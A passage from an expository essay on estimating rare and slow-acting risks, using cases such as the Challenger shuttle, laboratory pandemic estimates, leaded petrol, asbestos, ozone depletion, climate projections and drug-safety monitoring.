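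In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the official report on the 1986 Challenger disaster, Feynman reported that NASA's engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while its managers put it at 1 in 100,000. He pointed out that at the managers' figure, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

The shuttle had flown 24 times before Challenger's last flight. By the rule of three, 24 successes can't rule out a failure rate of one in eight. Those flights had also shown that hot gas was damaging the rubber rings that sealed the joints of the booster rockets. Each joint had a second ring as a backup, but cold weather stiffened both rings, so they could fail together.

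NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights, Challenger and then, in 2003, Columbia. The chance of at least two losses was about 39% by the engineers' estimate of the risk and about one in a million by the managers'. Near the end of the programme, NASA used what it had since learned to re-estimate the risk of the early flights at about 1 in 10 each. It put the last flights at about 1 in 90. If the early risk was 1 in 10, the shuttle had only an 8% chance of surviving its first 24 flights. Even the engineers had been too optimistic about those flights, although they were far closer than the managers.

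### One failure in a billion hours

Aviation authorities expect a failure that would destroy an airliner to happen less than about once in a billion flight hours. Testing can't show this because, by the rule of three, it would take 3 billion failure-free hours, which is some 340,000 years on one unit or 340 years on a thousand units running day and night.

Software makes the problem harder because every copy contains the same mistakes, so a second copy is no backup against them. In 1993, Butler and Finelli concluded in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that statistical models projecting how reliability improves as programmers fix faults still need far too much testing. Having separate teams write different versions of a program helps only if the versions don't fail together. If two versions each failed once in 100,000 hours and their failures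 were independent, both would fail in the same hour only once in ten billion hours. But proving independence would take as much testing as proving the whole system safe.

Butler and Finelli's conclusion means that nobody can measure the software's safety to that level, not that the software is unsafe. Littlewood likewise finds in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that the reliability anyone can claim on scientific grounds is "relatively modest".

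Aviation therefore relies on how aircraft are designed and built. Regulators require that no single failure can destroy an aircraft, so designers duplicate critical systems and try to keep the duplicates separate. Software teams must link every requirement to the code and tests that cover it, with stricter checks where a fault could kill people. *Design for Validation*, by Sally Johnson and Ricky Butler, recommends using few interacting parts and keeping their failures simple enough to model. Once an aircraft is in service, investigators study even minor incidents, and regulators can order a repair to every aircraft of that type.

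These rules depend on someone recognising which failures are critical. On the Boeing 737 MAX, a faulty reading from a single sensor could make the flight-control software push the nose down repeatedly. Boeing assumed that pilots would quickly correct this failure, so it did not class it as catastrophic or apply the target of one in a billion to it. Two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people.

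### A pandemic from a laboratory

Two published estimates of the chance that influenza research could start a pandemic differ by a factor of about 40 million. Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam altered H5N1 bird flu so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as stand-ins for humans. In 2014 the US government paused new funding for such experiments.

*Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (Lipsitch and Inglesby, 2014) supported the pause. American accident reports recorded four infections of workers in high-containment laboratories over 2,044 laboratory-years, or about 0.2% per laboratory per year. Using models of how influenza spreads, Lipsitch and Inglesby put the chance that an infected worker would start a pandemic at 5% to 60%. Multiplying the two gives each laboratory a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of starting a pandemic each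 year.

In *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*, Fouchier (2015) replied that his laboratory was much safer than average. He calculated that an infection there would spread to other people less than once in 33 billion years. The table below compares the upper ends of the two estimates.

| Where Fouchier's calculation differs | Reduction in risk | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Counts only virus infections (none, treated as fewer than one) instead of all four | 4 | Accident reports |
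| Assumes 10 workers instead of an average of 34 | 3.4 | Staff numbers |
| Sealed cabinets, training and working in pairs | 10 | Assumption |
| Vaccination | 2.9 | 65% effectiveness in healthy adults |
| Antiviral drugs after exposure | 5 | 80% effectiveness in studies |
| Infected workers give off less virus | 100 | Assumption, with some clinical evidence |
| Quarantine | 100 | About 100 contacts reduced to one or none |
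| Virus adapted to ferrets, not humans | 2 | Assumption |

In *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"*, Lipsitch and Inglesby challenged nearly every line of Fouchier's calculation. They called the factor of 10 for safety measures and the factor of 100 for quarantine arbitrary, and thought vaccines and drugs would reduce the virus's spread by a factor of 5 to 8, not 100. Many of the laboratories in the accident reports already used vaccines and drugs, so Fouchier counted part of their benefit twice.

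They also pointed out that he was wrong to infer a rate below 1 in 2,044 from zero virus infections in 2,044 laboratory-years. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 3 in 2,044, or about 0.15%, which is hardly lower than the 0.2% he was trying to replace. The true limit is higher still, because nobody worked with viruses in many of those laboratory-years.

The biggest weakness in Fouchier's estimate is that he multiplied the safeguards as if they were independent. Quarantine and prompt treatment both depend on someone noticing the exposure. Suppose one infection in 20 goes unnoticed, and those workers shed virus and meet people as usual. Reduced shedding and quarantine together then cut the risk by a factor of about 20, not 10,000. With everything else unchanged, his estimate falls from 33 billion years to about 67 million. Material can also leave the laboratory. In three incidents at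 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, staff sent out samples that they wrongly believed were harmless or uncontaminated, and the original laboratory's safeguards could not protect the people who received them.

Lipsitch and Inglesby's figures are also uncertain. They accept that laboratories with extra safeguards may be safer than average, and that a virus that spreads between ferrets may not spread between people. Their second source of data, from US government laboratories, gives about one infection per 100 full-time worker-years. For a laboratory with ten full-time workers, that is about a 10% chance of an infection each year, roughly 50 times the rate from the accident reports.

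Lipsitch and Inglesby also made an arithmetic mistake. They first gave the possible death toll as 2 million to 1.4 billion, then corrected it to 20 million to 1.6 billion in an erratum (Lipsitch and Inglesby, 2015). A careful reader could have caught the mistake, because a 0.01% chance of 2 million deaths gives an expected toll of 200 a year, not the 2,000 they printed.

Other estimates are closer to theirs than to Fouchier's. Klotz (2015) arrived at about 3 in 100,000 in *Comments on Fouchier's calculation of risk and elapsed time for escape*. The US government commissioned a separate assessment from the consulting firm Gryphon Scientific. According to *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, that assessment implied a yearly risk of 0.002% to 0.1% for all such research in the United States. The top of that range is 50 times the bottom. Two members of the firm, Ritterson and Casagrande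 (2017), later called for basic research on laboratory safety, in *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed To Reduce Risk of Laboratory Accidents*.

Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate is the better starting point because it begins with actual accidents, though it may be too high for the best laboratories. Fouchier's is too fragile to use. If there is even a 1% chance that his safeguards don't reduce the risk at all, Lipsitch and Inglesby's lowest figure gives a risk of one in a million a year, about 30,000 times his upper estimate. Still, his list of safeguards shows what researchers should measure, such as how often workers fail to notice an exposure.

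### Using the trees without trusting the total

Fault trees and event trees are most useful for finding weak points. Rasmussen's team found that a problem with check valves, which let water flow only one way, contributed most to the risk of a core melt in one type of reactor. By 1978 the affected plants had dealt with the problem, which they could do without knowing whether the chance of a core melt was one in 5,000 or one in 50,000.

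The method also works well for ranking repairs, because many errors affect all the options equally. In the two-pump plant, separating the power supplies reduces the risk far more than adding a third pump to the shared supply. That remains true if the plant loses normal cooling every year instead of every ten years. But a ranking can be wrong if the analyst left something out. If the plant is exposed to the flood, neither repair helps much, and the pumps need to be on higher ground.

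The totals are least reliable when they are very small. In a later study of five American plants, the NRC advised caution about any core-damage rate below one in 100,000 a year because of remaining uncertainties. By then, engineers had discovered kinds of failure that were poorly understood in 1975, including leaking pump seals and unexpected links between systems. Designers of some newer reactors claim less than one core melt per million reactor-years. Testing that claim by experience would take 3 million reactor-years without a melt, or 7,500 years for a fleet of 400 reactors.

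The physicist Frank von Hippel, one of Lewis's colleagues, doubted that anyone could use the method to show with high confidence that the risk was far below the limit set by experience. His doubt still seems justified for any system whose worst failures would have a shared cause. Anyone who receives such an analysis should ask which events could defeat several safeguards at once and how the analysts estimated the frequency of those events. They can also find errors long before a core melts by comparing the predicted rates of minor failures with the plant's records.

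## Finding slow, diffuse harms

Researchers have to find a slow, diffuse harm by counting cases, because it adds only a few to an illness that people were already getting. There is no broken part to inspect, as there is when a pump fails.

Suppose a disease strikes 1 in 1,000 people a year, and a chemical raises the rate by 10%, to 1.1 in 1,000. The counts of cases among exposed and unexposed people both vary by chance, so the difference has to be large enough to stand out. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect (80% power), and accept a 5% chance of reporting one that doesn't exist. The number of person-years they need in each group (one person followed for one year is one person-year) is then roughly

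n = 7.85 × (p₁ + p₂) / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two yearly rates, and 7.85 follows from the 80% and the 5%. The table applies this to increases of different sizes.

| Increase in the disease | Person-years needed in each group | Extra cases a year among 100 million exposed people |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 24,000 | 100,000 |
| 50% | 79,000 | 50,000 |
| 10% | 1.6 million | 10,000 |
| 5% | 6.4 million | 5,000 |
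| 1% | 158 million | 1,000 |

Few studies are large enough to detect the effects in the lower rows. A study that follows 20,000 people in each group for ten years has only about a one in six chance of detecting the 10% increase. Even if it finds exactly the same rate in both groups, its margin of error would include an increase of nearly 20,000 cases a year among 100 million people. Anyone who hears that a study found no effect should ask how large an effect it could have missed, and multiply that by the number of people exposed.

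A bigger study doesn't help if the groups differ in some other way. Suppose the disease is lung cancer, and smokers get it at ten times the rate of non-smokers. If 20% of the unexposed group and 23% of the exposed group smoke, the exposed group will have about 10% more lung cancer even if the chemical is harmless. If the exposed group smokes less instead, the difference could hide a real effect.

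A study cannot detect a disease that appears after the study ends, no matter how many people it includes. If the disease takes 30 years to appear, people will also have accumulated 30 years of exposure by the time anyone sees the first cases.

Universal exposure causes a different problem, because researchers have no unexposed people to compare with. If the "unexposed" group has had half as much of the chemical as the exposed group, researchers will see only about half of the true effect, and they will need about four times as many people to detect that smaller effect.

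### A small shift in an average

Some harms make everyone slightly worse off without giving anyone a recognisable disease. IQ scores have an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, so about 2.3% of people score below 70, a common cutoff for intellectual disability. If everyone loses 5 points, that share rises to 4.8%. Among a million children, about 25,000 more would score below 70, and the number scoring above 130 would fall by more than half.

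A diffuse harm can be easier to detect than a rare disease if researchers measure everyone in the study. They need about 140 children in each group to detect a 5-point difference in average IQ, but about 850 if they only count the children who score below 70. They must still find a group with low exposure and account for differences in family background.

### Eight patients

Doctors began prescribing diethylstilbestrol (DES), a synthetic oestrogen, to pregnant women in the 1940s, hoping to prevent miscarriages. In the late 1960s, doctors in Boston saw several young women with a vaginal cancer that was almost unknown at their age. In 1971, Arthur Herbst and two colleagues reported a study of eight patients that compared each with four other women born at about the same time in the same hospital. Seven of the eight patients' mothers had taken DES during the pregnancy, and none of the other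 32 mothers had.

If DES had nothing to do with the cancer, each of those seven mothers would have had a one-in-five chance of being the patient's mother in her matched set. The chance that all seven would be is one in 5⁷, or about one in 78,000. Within months, the US Food and Drug Administration told doctors to stop giving DES to pregnant women.

Eight patients were enough because the cancer was so rare without DES that the extra cases stood out. Only about one exposed daughter in a thousand developed it, and an increase that small in a common cancer would have gone unnoticed. DES also caused more common problems. In 2011, Robert Hoover and colleagues reported on some 4,600 exposed daughters and 1,900 unexposed women. By age 45, 33% of the exposed women had experienced infertility, compared with 16% of the unexposed women. Measuring that difference reliably took thousands of women and decades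 of follow-up.

### Leaded petrol

In 1921 Thomas Midgley, a chemist at General Motors, found that tetraethyl lead stopped petrol from igniting too early in the engine. General Motors, DuPont and Standard Oil later formed the Ethyl Corporation to make it, and leaded petrol went on sale in 1923. The US Surgeon General, the government's senior public health doctor, had asked whether anyone had considered the danger to the public. *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*, by Needleman and Gee, reports that Midgley replied that the question had been given "very serious consideration", although there were no experimental data.

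In October 1924, workers making the gasoline additive tetraethyl lead at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey began to hallucinate. Five died within days, and another 35 had severe symptoms. At least six more died at two other plants. The cause was easy to find because the men handled the same chemical and fell ill suddenly with striking symptoms. Drivers and pedestrians would breathe much smaller amounts for decades, and nobody had studied what that would do.

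In May 1925 the Surgeon General held a conference on leaded petrol in Washington, which lasted less than seven hours. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, predicted that lead poisoning would develop so gradually that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before the public noticed. He and the other critics knew that lead builds up in the body, but they had no measurements of harm to the public. Emery Hayhurst, an Ohio health official and paid consultant to Ethyl, which sold the lead additive, argued that 27 months of sales should already have revealed any poisonings. That might be a fair test for a poison that kills within days, but not for one that builds up slowly, as lead does.

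Robert Kehoe, a doctor whom General Motors had hired to investigate the plants, told the conference that the companies would stop selling leaded petrol at once if anyone showed that it was "an actual hazard" to the public. Until then, he said, nobody should give up such a useful product "on the basis of opinion". Nriagu (1998), in *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe's Paradigm of "Show Me the Data"*, explains why this rule suited the companies. If leaded petrol was harmless, they had been right to sell it, and if it was harmful, they could keep selling it for the decades their critics would need to prove it. A doctor named Touart, who had treated some of the workers, proposed the opposite rule, which would keep leaded petrol off the market until someone showed conclusively that it wasn't poisonous. But nobody could ever satisfy that rule if it were taken literally.

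The companies had suspended sales before the conference, and the Surgeon General appointed a committee to study the danger. In seven months it examined 252 garage attendants, drivers and factory workers, and found "no good grounds for prohibiting" leaded petrol. Even if all 252 had been exposed and none had fallen ill, the true poisoning rate could have been as high as 1.2% by the rule of three. The study also included no children. The committee warned that wider use or longer exposure might reveal chronic disease, and said the investigation "must not be allowed to lapse". The Public Health Service refused to pay for more research and, on Kehoe's advice, left it to the industry. Sales resumed in 1926.

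Kehoe then directed a laboratory that Ethyl, DuPont and General Motors had paid for, and was also Ethyl's medical director. He wrote that his laboratory was the only source of new information on safe levels of lead. When he found lead in workers who didn't handle the additive, he concluded that the body normally contained some lead and could tolerate it. Critics pointed out that these men worked in the same contaminated plant. Kehoe went to a remote farming village in Mexico for a better comparison, but found lead in the villagers and their utensils too. He took this as further proof that such levels were natural. Meanwhile, about 90% of American petrol contained lead between 1930 and 1976 (Kovarik, 2005, *ETHYL*).

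The challenge came from Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology. He had measured the age of the Earth from lead isotopes, and had to keep modern lead from contaminating his samples. In 1965 he estimated that Americans carried about 100 times the natural amount of lead in their bodies. (Needleman and Gee give both 100 and 600.) Kehoe reviewed Patterson's paper for the journal and recommended publishing it so that others could demolish it.

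City air contained about 1 microgram of lead per cubic metre, which was 1% of the level Kehoe considered safe but 2,000 times Patterson's estimate of the natural level. Patterson had shown that nobody could call typical levels safe on the grounds that they were natural, but he had not proved that they were harmful.

Herbert Needleman, a doctor who later co-wrote the account with Gee, looked for the harm in children. He collected milk teeth, which store lead for years, from more than 2,000 children. In 1979 he compared 58 children whose teeth had the most lead with 100 whose teeth had the least. The high-lead group scored about 5 points lower on IQ tests. Differences between the families could have explained some of the gap, and the industry attacked the study.

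Later research has supported Needleman. A pooled analysis of seven groups of children found that IQ fell by about 6 points as lead in the blood rose from below 1 to 10 micrograms per decilitre, and by less as it rose from 10 to 20. Kehoe had told Congress in 1966 that lead poisoning in young children did not occur below about 80 micrograms. The average American child had 13.7 in 1976, which was well below Kehoe's threshold but within the range where the pooled analysis found lower IQs.

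Regulators acted before Needleman published his results. In 1970 General Motors announced that it would fit catalytic converters to reduce other pollutants. Lead ruins the platinum inside them, so these cars needed unleaded petrol. In 1973 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) separately limited lead in petrol to protect health. The industry sued, but in 1976 an appeals court ruled that the agency could act before harm occurred. The United States completed its phase-out in the mid-1990s, and Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in 2021.

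The phase-out also gave researchers a comparison they had lacked while everyone was exposed, because they could now compare the same population before and after. Between 1976 and 1980, the lead used in American petrol fell by half, and a national survey found that average blood lead fell by 37%. By 2000, the average child's level had fallen to 2.0.

Needleman and Gee report that this decline, which also reflects the removal of lead from food cans and paint, raised average IQ by an estimated 5 to 6 points. They also cite an economic study by Scott Grosse and colleagues that put the gain at 2.2 to 4.7 points. In 2022, Michael McFarland and colleagues estimated that leaded petrol had cost Americans alive in 2015 824 million IQ points, or about 2.6 per person. Researchers can't measure such losses directly, so they estimate them from blood-lead levels and the relationship between blood lead and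 IQ found in studies of children. If other differences between families explain part of that relationship, the true losses are smaller than estimated.

### Errors in the science and in the rule

Several of the errors were scientific. Researchers looked for death and severe illness in adult men, although *Round and Round It Goes* notes that dozens of medical articles in the first half of the century described lead poisoning in children. They also tested too few people for too short a time. Kehoe chose contaminated comparison groups, assumed that the body excretes lead as fast as it absorbs it, and assumed that lead does no harm below the level that causes obvious illness. Better research could have corrected all of these errors, and Henderson and others had pointed out the comparison group problem by 1925.

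The committee's report shows the difference between bad science and a bad rule. The study was weak, but the committee described the weaknesses and asked for the research that would fix them. Kehoe's rule let sales continue without that research, so the companies had little reason to look for harm, and nobody else had the money to look.

Britain made a similar mistake in the 1980s. Erik Millstone reports in Needleman and Gee's chapter that the government asked its medical advisers whether the evidence proved that lead was doing children "obvious harm". Evidence that lead probably did some harm could not meet that standard. In 1982 the government also set 25 micrograms per decilitre as the blood lead level at which officials should act, after a survey had shown that most people were below it.

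The rule seems to have delayed action more than the scientific errors did. Better studies might have found the effect on children decades earlier, but a different rule could have prevented the exposure in 1926 with the knowledge available then. It would have raised costs, because alcohol, which also prevented knocking when blended with petrol, was more expensive. Official tests in 1933 found that the blend performed almost as well as leaded petrol.

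### Asbestos

Asbestos harmed workers so badly that inspectors noticed the harm early. In 1898 Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, reported that asbestos dust was damaging workers' health and that its particles looked sharp and jagged under a microscope. In 1906 a London doctor, Montague Murray, told a government committee about a patient who had died of scarred lungs. The man had said he was the last survivor of ten people who had worked in the same room.

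In 1930 two government investigators, Edward Merewether and Charles Price, reported on 363 asbestos workers. About a quarter had scarred lungs, including roughly four-fifths of those who had worked with asbestos for 20 years or more. A survey of recent recruits would have found almost no scarring. Britain introduced dust controls the next year.

Asbestos also causes cancer, and this took much longer to establish. In 1955 the epidemiologist Richard Doll found about ten times the expected rate of lung cancer among men who had worked in very dusty conditions for at least 20 years. In 1960 Christopher Wagner and colleagues described 33 South African patients with mesothelioma, a rare cancer of the lining of the lungs or abdomen. Nearly all had lived or worked near asbestos, and some had been exposed only as children.

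Mesothelioma is as distinctive as the cancer that DES caused, but it usually appears 30 to 50 years after exposure. The lack of mesothelioma cases in the 1930s was therefore no evidence that the new dust controls were strict enough. Britain banned blue and brown asbestos in 1985 and white asbestos in 1999. The European Union's ban took full effect in 2005, and the United States banned white asbestos, the last type in use there, in 2024. British asbestos consumption had peaked by the 1970s, but about 2,500 people a year were still dying of mesothelioma in the 2010s.

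### The ozone layer

Scientists warned about chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in spray cans and refrigerators, before anyone had seen any damage. CFCs are so stable that they drift up into the stratosphere. In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that strong ultraviolet light there would break them apart and release chlorine. The chlorine would then destroy ozone, which protects people from the radiation that causes skin cancer:

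1. Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂
2. ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The second reaction releases the chlorine atom again, so a single atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules.

The United States and a few other countries banned most CFC spray cans within several years. Scientists were much less sure how much ozone the world would lose. In 1976 the US National Academy of Sciences estimated that the eventual global loss would be about 7%. It raised the estimate to about 16% in 1979 and lowered it to 2 to 4% in 1984, so the estimate was low when the worst damage was discovered.

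In 1985 Joseph Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone over their station had fallen by more than a third since the 1970s. A NASA satellite had recorded the loss too, but its software flagged very low readings as suspect because nobody had seen such values before. NASA kept the flagged readings, contrary to the popular story that the computer threw them away, and its scientists were already checking them when Farman's paper appeared.

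Nobody had predicted the Antarctic ozone hole. Molina and Rowland had correctly predicted that chlorine from CFCs would deplete ozone, but models included reactions between gases and left out the reactions on ice clouds that led to the largest loss. These clouds form in the extreme cold of the Antarctic winter, and reactions on their surfaces turn chlorine into forms that destroy ozone in spring.

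Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, before scientists had fully established the cause of the Antarctic ozone hole. It required rich countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century, and later amendments required a complete phase-out. DuPont, the largest manufacturer, had promised in the 1970s to stop production if credible evidence showed that CFCs threatened health, much as Kehoe had promised for leaded petrol. The company announced a phase-out in 1988, after a large scientific panel found that ozone was also declining over the northern hemisphere. A UN-backed assessment in 2022 projected that ozone over Antarctica would return to its 1980 level by about 2066.

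Governments acted against ozone-depleting chemicals without waiting decades to count the extra skin cancers. Scientists had measured the loss of ozone, an earlier step between the chemicals and the disease.

### Projections of the climate

Early climate projections are now old enough to check. In 1988 James Hansen and colleagues at NASA projected warming under three emissions scenarios. RealClimate's *Model-Observation Comparisons*, a page run by climate scientists, compares their projections with the warming since 1984. The projections were 0.35, 0.29 and 0.15°C a decade for the high, middle and low scenarios, and actual warming has averaged 0.23°C a decade. The middle scenario was closest to actual emissions, and its projection was about a quarter too high. That scenario assumed more CFCs and methane than the world went on to emit, and the Montreal Protocol is one reason emissions were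 lower.

A climate projection can fail because the physics is wrong or because people emit more or less than expected. Hausfather, Drake and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating the performance of past climate model projections*, separated these errors for 17 projections published between 1970 and 2007. According to NASA's summary, ten projections closely matched the observed warming, and 14 did after a correction for actual emissions and other influences on the climate. The models did not systematically overestimate or underestimate warming. The corrected results are a better test of the physics, but a government relying on the projections at the time would have had only the uncorrected ones.

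The most recent climate models are not all better than earlier ones. RealClimate notes that some of them respond more strongly to carbon dioxide than the observations support, so it also shows results for a subset that excludes the outliers. Which models to trust is still disputed, and past accuracy can't settle the question yet. *The world is on track to warm 25% more*, from IntelliNews, reports a new analysis that grades the models differently and puts warming under current policies at 3.25°C, well above official projections.

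In 2009 the EPA found that greenhouse gases endanger health and welfare. The US National Academies' *Effects of Human-Caused Greenhouse Gas Emissions on U.S. Climate, Health, and Welfare* (2025) concluded that this finding was accurate and that longer records had strengthened it. The review also found risks that were not apparent in 2009. Forster (2026) estimates that average warming in 2016–2025 was 1.26°C above the late nineteenth century, and that people caused about 1.24°C of it.

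Early sea-level projections were also close, though partly by luck. In 1996 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, projected a rise of almost 8 centimetres over 30 years. Tulane University's 2025 summary of its scientists' research, *Study finds sea-level projections from the 1990s were spot on*, gives the actual rise as 9 centimetres. But the panel underestimated the contribution of melting ice sheets by more than 2 centimetres. Its estimates of the other contributions must have been about a centimetre too high in total, which offset part of the error. Ice sheets matter most for catastrophic risk because they could raise the sea by metres.

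### Whether scientists err towards caution

In 2013 Keynyn Brysse and colleagues argued that climate scientists tend to understate future change because they value restraint and fear looking alarmist. Sea level projections provide some support for this. The IPCC's 2007 report left rapid changes in ice sheet flow out of its main projections because scientists couldn't yet model them. In *Sea level in the IPCC 6th assessment report (AR6)*, Stefan Rahmstorf (2021) notes that the panel had again raised its projections for 2100. The panel also said it could not rule out a rise of nearly 2 metres by then if emissions were very high.

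Other evidence conflicts with this. Hausfather and colleagues found no consistent bias in temperature projections, and Hansen's middle scenario was too high. Camargo's *A comparison between regional sea-level projections and observations* finds that regional projections match observations, within a 90% confidence interval, over 96% of the ocean. The projections tended to overestimate how much of the rise came from added water, including melted ice.

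Scientists seem to judge dangers well where they understand the main processes, but they can badly underestimate a danger when they leave out a process because they can't model it. This explanation fits the evidence and is narrower than general timidity. Scientists failed to predict the ozone hole because of the same kind of omission. Listing a process as "not included" in effect sets its contribution to zero, even though the wording sounds cautious, so readers should ask for a separate estimate of that contribution, however wide the range.

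### Comparing the cases

| | Leaded petrol | Asbestos | DES | Ozone | Climate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known mechanism | Lead accumulates, known by 1925 | Damage from dust suspected by 1898, cancer much later | Unknown in 1971 | Proposed in 1974, but incomplete | Basic physics known since the 1800s |
| Measurable exposure | Yes, but no unexposed group | At work, poorly elsewhere | Medical records | CFCs in the air | Carbon dioxide in the air |
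| Distinctive effect | Only at high doses | Yes, after decades | Yes, a very rare cancer | Yes, a seasonal hole | Yes, a pattern of warming at different heights |
| Independent researchers | Few before the 1960s | Some from the start | Yes | Many | Many |
| Available substitutes | Alcohol, at a higher cost | For many uses | Not needed, as DES didn't prevent miscarriages | For most uses by the late 1980s | Growing, but needed across the whole economy |
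| From warning to first national limits | About 50 years | 33 years for dust, about 90 for a ban on some types | Months | About 4 years | Still partial |

A known mechanism was not enough. Doctors knew in 1925 that lead accumulates in the body, but the companies could still say that nobody had shown harm at low doses. A distinctive effect helped most with DES, but the one caused by asbestos appeared too late to help people who had already breathed the dust.

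Leaded petrol and CFCs are the closest cases to compare because Thomas Midgley developed both, DuPont made both, and manufacturers promised to stop making each if evidence of harm appeared. Companies paid for nearly all the research that could have found such evidence for leaded petrol, while universities and government agencies did much of the research on CFCs. This independent research probably made a large difference, but manufacturers also expected to sell substitutes for CFCs, so the comparison can't show how much each factor contributed.

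Climate change shows that detecting a harm and stopping it depend on different things. Many independent researchers, working from a known mechanism and good measurements, made projections that largely came true. Governments have still acted slowly, because replacing fossil fuels means changing power stations, vehicles, factories and heating, whereas ending the use of CFCs affected a few industries.

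## Monitoring a technology after release

By the time scientists had measured how fast the climate was warming, power stations, vehicles and factories already ran on fossil fuels. David Collingridge, a British historian of science, described this pattern in 1980, and it is known as Collingridge's dilemma. Early in a technology's life, governments can easily change or stop it, but they know too little about its harms to choose what to do. Once they know more, people and companies depend on the technology and resist any change.

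Testing before release can rarely show whether a technology causes slow harms. If a company tries a drug on 3,000 people for a year, it has about a 74% chance of seeing no case of a reaction that affects one person in 10,000, and a one-year trial can't detect harms that take 20 years to appear. Other harms come only from mass use. A few cars running on leaded petrol, for example, would not have raised the lead in everyone's blood.

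*Social Control of Technological Risks* argues that the dilemma is less serious than it sounds, because new technologies often do harm in familiar ways. A new kind of engine still gives off known pollutants, which regulators know how to limit. According to the article, the dilemma is likely to be more serious when the harm depends on how people and institutions respond to the technology, or when the technology is a broad capability with no fixed use. Monitoring can help in these cases by producing knowledge while it is still practical to change course.

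### Six steps

1. Record a baseline before release. Researchers have to choose what to measure before they know what the harm will be, so they should include general health or employment as well as the harm they suspect. A baseline fails if exposure has already begun, because the "before" figure then includes some of the effect.
2. Measure exposure directly. The choice is between sales figures, people's memories, and a measurement in the body or a log of use. Poor measurements hide real effects. If researchers put a quarter of the people in each of two equal groups in the wrong one, they will see only half of the true difference.
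3. Keep a comparison group by staggering the release. Suppose a disease rises from 10 to 14 cases per 10,000 people in towns that get a product this year, and from 10 to 12 in towns that must wait. The product then accounts for two of the four extra cases. Someone has to choose which towns go first, preferably by lot. The comparison fails if people in the waiting towns get the product anyway, or if the harm takes longer to appear than the wait.
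4. Choose early indicators, such as ozone loss for skin cancer. An earlier indicator gives more time to act but may be a worse guide to the harm. Doctors used to give heart attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, a known warning sign. In 1989 a trial found that two of these drugs more than doubled the death rate.
5. Archive samples or data. Researchers must decide what to keep, for how long and who may use it. When 3M looked for human blood free of PFAS, a group of long-lasting synthetic chemicals that it had made for decades, it found some in stored samples from Korean War recruits. An archive fails if the samples decay or if their owner can refuse access.
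6. Fix in advance what result triggers what action. A low trigger causes more false alarms, and a high one misses more hazards. With 20 harmless indicators, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, there is a 64% chance that at least one goes off. The step fails if the people bound by the rule can rewrite it once the result is inconvenient.

Companies sometimes stagger a release for their own reasons. Facebook opened to American colleges one after another between 2004 and 2006. Luca Braghieri and two colleagues later used student health surveys from those years to compare colleges that had Facebook with colleges that didn't have it yet, and found that students' mental health worsened after it arrived. The comparison was possible only because the surveys already existed. Their paper came out in 2022, when Facebook had nearly three billion users.

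### Lead in American blood

The American survey that found falling blood lead between 1976 and 1980 was a general check on the nation's health and diet. Mobile clinics visited 64 places and measured lead in the blood of nearly 10,000 people. The average fell from 14.6 to 9.2 micrograms per decilitre. Joseph Annest and colleagues reported in 1983 that average blood lead had closely followed the amount of lead sold in petrol.

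The survey measured exposure well but had no comparison group, because the amount of lead in petrol was falling across the whole country. The clinics also visited different places in different years and seasons, so the lead industry could argue that the order of the visits explained the fall in blood lead. Annest and colleagues adjusted for region, season, income and age, and the fall remained. It also appeared in men and women, black and white people, and children and adults.

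That left food cans and paint, which also contained less lead by then. If halving the lead in petrol had caused the whole 37% fall, petrol would have supplied about three-quarters of the lead in Americans' blood. Researchers in northern Italy measured petrol's share more directly. In the late 1970s, refiners there switched to lead with an unusual mix of isotopes, which let researchers trace it. They found that about a quarter of the lead in the blood of people in Turin came from petrol. This probably understates petrol's share, because lead from older petrol, already in soil, food and bones, did not have the same mix of isotopes.

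Regulators cared less about the precise share than about the clear evidence that cutting lead in petrol lowered lead in people. In 1982 the Reagan administration considered loosening the limits, but the EPA ended up tightening them. The next year an appeals court said the evidence would justify banning lead from petrol entirely. In 1985 the EPA ordered refiners to cut the lead in leaded petrol by 91%, to a tenth of a gram per gallon, from the start of 1986. The survey's results did not automatically trigger any action, so their effect depended on officials' willingness to use them.

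### Watching for the side effects of drugs

A West German company began selling thalidomide as a sedative in 1957, and many women took it for morning sickness. More than 10,000 babies were born with severe defects, often very short or missing limbs. Although such defects were rare and striking, it took until 1961 for two doctors, Widukind Lenz in Hamburg and William McBride in Sydney, to connect them with the drug.

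Britain set up its Yellow Card scheme in 1964 so that doctors could report suspected drug reactions to a central office, and other countries built similar systems. They are cheap and cover every drug on the market, but a 2006 review of 37 studies by Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir found that a median of 94% of reactions went unreported. In the middle half of the studies, the figure ranged from 82% to 98%. At those rates, 100 reports could represent anywhere from about 560 to 5,000 cases. The reports also don't show how many people took the drug.

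Analysts partly solve this problem by comparing proportions. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 reports about a new drug mention liver failure (2%), compared with 1,000 of the 200,000 reports about all other drugs (0.5%). The ratio is 4. Under-reporting cancels out if doctors miss the same share of liver failures and other reactions for every drug. In 2001 Stephen Evans and colleagues proposed investigating any drug and reaction with at least three cases, a ratio of at least 2 and a chi-squared statistic (a test for chance) of at least 4. These criteria are fixed in advance, but meeting them only starts an investigation. News coverage can also cause a drug to meet them, by prompting doctors to report it more than others.

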